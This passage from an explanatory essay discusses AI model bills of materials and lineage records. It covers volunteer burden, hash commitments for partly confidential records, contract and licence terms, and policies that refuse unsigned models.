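
The elements needed for lineage are among the easier to define. For example, "the SHA-256 hash of the parent's weights file" leaves little room for interpretation, provided everyone agrees on which file to hash. It would make sense to define these elements first and leave items such as security controls for later.

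### Will the records become paperwork?

The fear that bills of materials will become paperwork is well founded, because practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' study had no clear use for the SBOMs they collected. Automatic generators could make this worse by filling in the form without adding information.

Supporters don't claim that a bill of materials protects anyone by itself. The G7 group says organisations must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Friedman and Leiserson say the data doesn't significantly improve customers' security until somebody uses it to respond to a new risk.

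Buyers could hold drills to test whether a supplier's records are usable. A customer might send D the hash of an imaginary defective model and ask which of D's services descend from it. If D takes three weeks to answer, its bills are probably of little use for tracing a real defect. Drills wouldn't reveal that a supplier had declared a false parent, so customers would also need to compare some models' weights with those of their declared parents. CISA suggests something similar for ordinary software, where analysis of the finished program can reveal components missing from the bill.

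Raidman complained instead that the G7 guidance doesn't deal adequately with what happens when a system runs. Friedman and Leiserson concede that AI bills in general have a similar limit, because an AI system may call on new tools and data while it works. A bill that lists the model D installed therefore can't fully describe what the service later did.

### The burden on volunteers

If customers demanded a full bill of materials for every file, volunteers like C might stop publishing, because they can't hire somebody to do the work as companies can. Daniel Bardenstein, who runs the security company Manifest Cyber, was concerned that even organisations might find the G7 guidance hard to implement.

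C doesn't have to do most of the work, because someone other than the model's producer can write the bill. D earns money from C's file and could write and sign the bill, marking anything it couldn't find out as unknown. C would have to supply only what nobody else can reliably know, mainly the inputs needed to rebuild the file. The quantizing program could record most of these automatically.

The same reasoning supports the Act's exclusion of non-commercial suppliers. But the exclusion leaves a gap, because a sabotaged file is just as dangerous when a volunteer publishes it. Making D responsible for the files it sells access to would close much of this gap without regulating C.

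### Disclosing part of a record

B could publicly name its model's parent and keep its training data confidential. For the confidential part, it could hash the full record together with a long random number and publish the hash in a signed statement. If a dispute arose a year later, B would give the record and the number to an auditor, who could recompute the hash and confirm that B hadn't changed the record since publishing the hash.

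The random number matters because some secrets are easy to guess. If B hashed only the name of a parent model, a competitor could hash the names of well-known base models and see which one matched. The method prevents later changes to a record, but a record that was false from the start would still pass the check.

Hiding the parent model's identity makes recalls harder, because customers can't look up a model they can't identify. B could instead promise to tell customers whether a particular model is the parent. But a customer could then ask about one base model after another until B said yes, so B might agree to answer only after somebody had published a credible defect notice. Customers would have to rely on B to answer honestly when the truth would damage it most.

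A company could also rely on an outside certificate. In Friedman and Leiserson's example, a European company that wants to avoid training data collected outside a data protection regime could accept a third party's assessment without seeing the data sources.

### Contracts and licences

A bill of materials makes a contract easier to enforce. Friedman and Leiserson note that if a product differs from its bill, the difference itself can be a breach of contract. D's customers wouldn't have to prove that the wrong model had harmed them. A contract could also require D to report a defective ancestor within a fixed number of days and to allow audits.

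Contracts bind only the people who sign them, and C has no contract with D's customers. D would have to accept responsibility for C's file, which would give D a reason to check the file first. D might also prefer to buy directly from B, which can offer a warranty.

Lab A could use Larch's licence to set terms for people with whom it has no other agreement. The Commission's guidelines let a free and open-source licence require credit to the original developer without losing the exemption from documentation, so A could require every derivative to name Larch. It is less clear whether requiring a hash and a signed lineage record would still count as requiring credit. A licence also won't stop a publisher who has already broken it and is hiding the parent model for that reason.

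### Refusing unsigned models

Customers can also refuse to run any model without an acceptable signature. Maven Central's experience suggests that such a rule can change what publishers do. The rule works best when the buyer is large, because a government or a major hub can make signing worthwhile for thousands of publishers. A small company that refuses unsigned models may only reduce its own choice of models.

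To check a chain of records, the customer has to decide which signers to trust. It also needs a way to add new signers, or C could never qualify. Customers could start by recording which models would fail the check, then set a date to start refusing them, much as Friedman and Leiserson propose for bills of materials.

D's customers don't install any model, so they can't enforce such a rule on their own machines. They would have to put it in their contract with D and ask for evidence that D follows it, such as a signed statement from a trusted execution environment.
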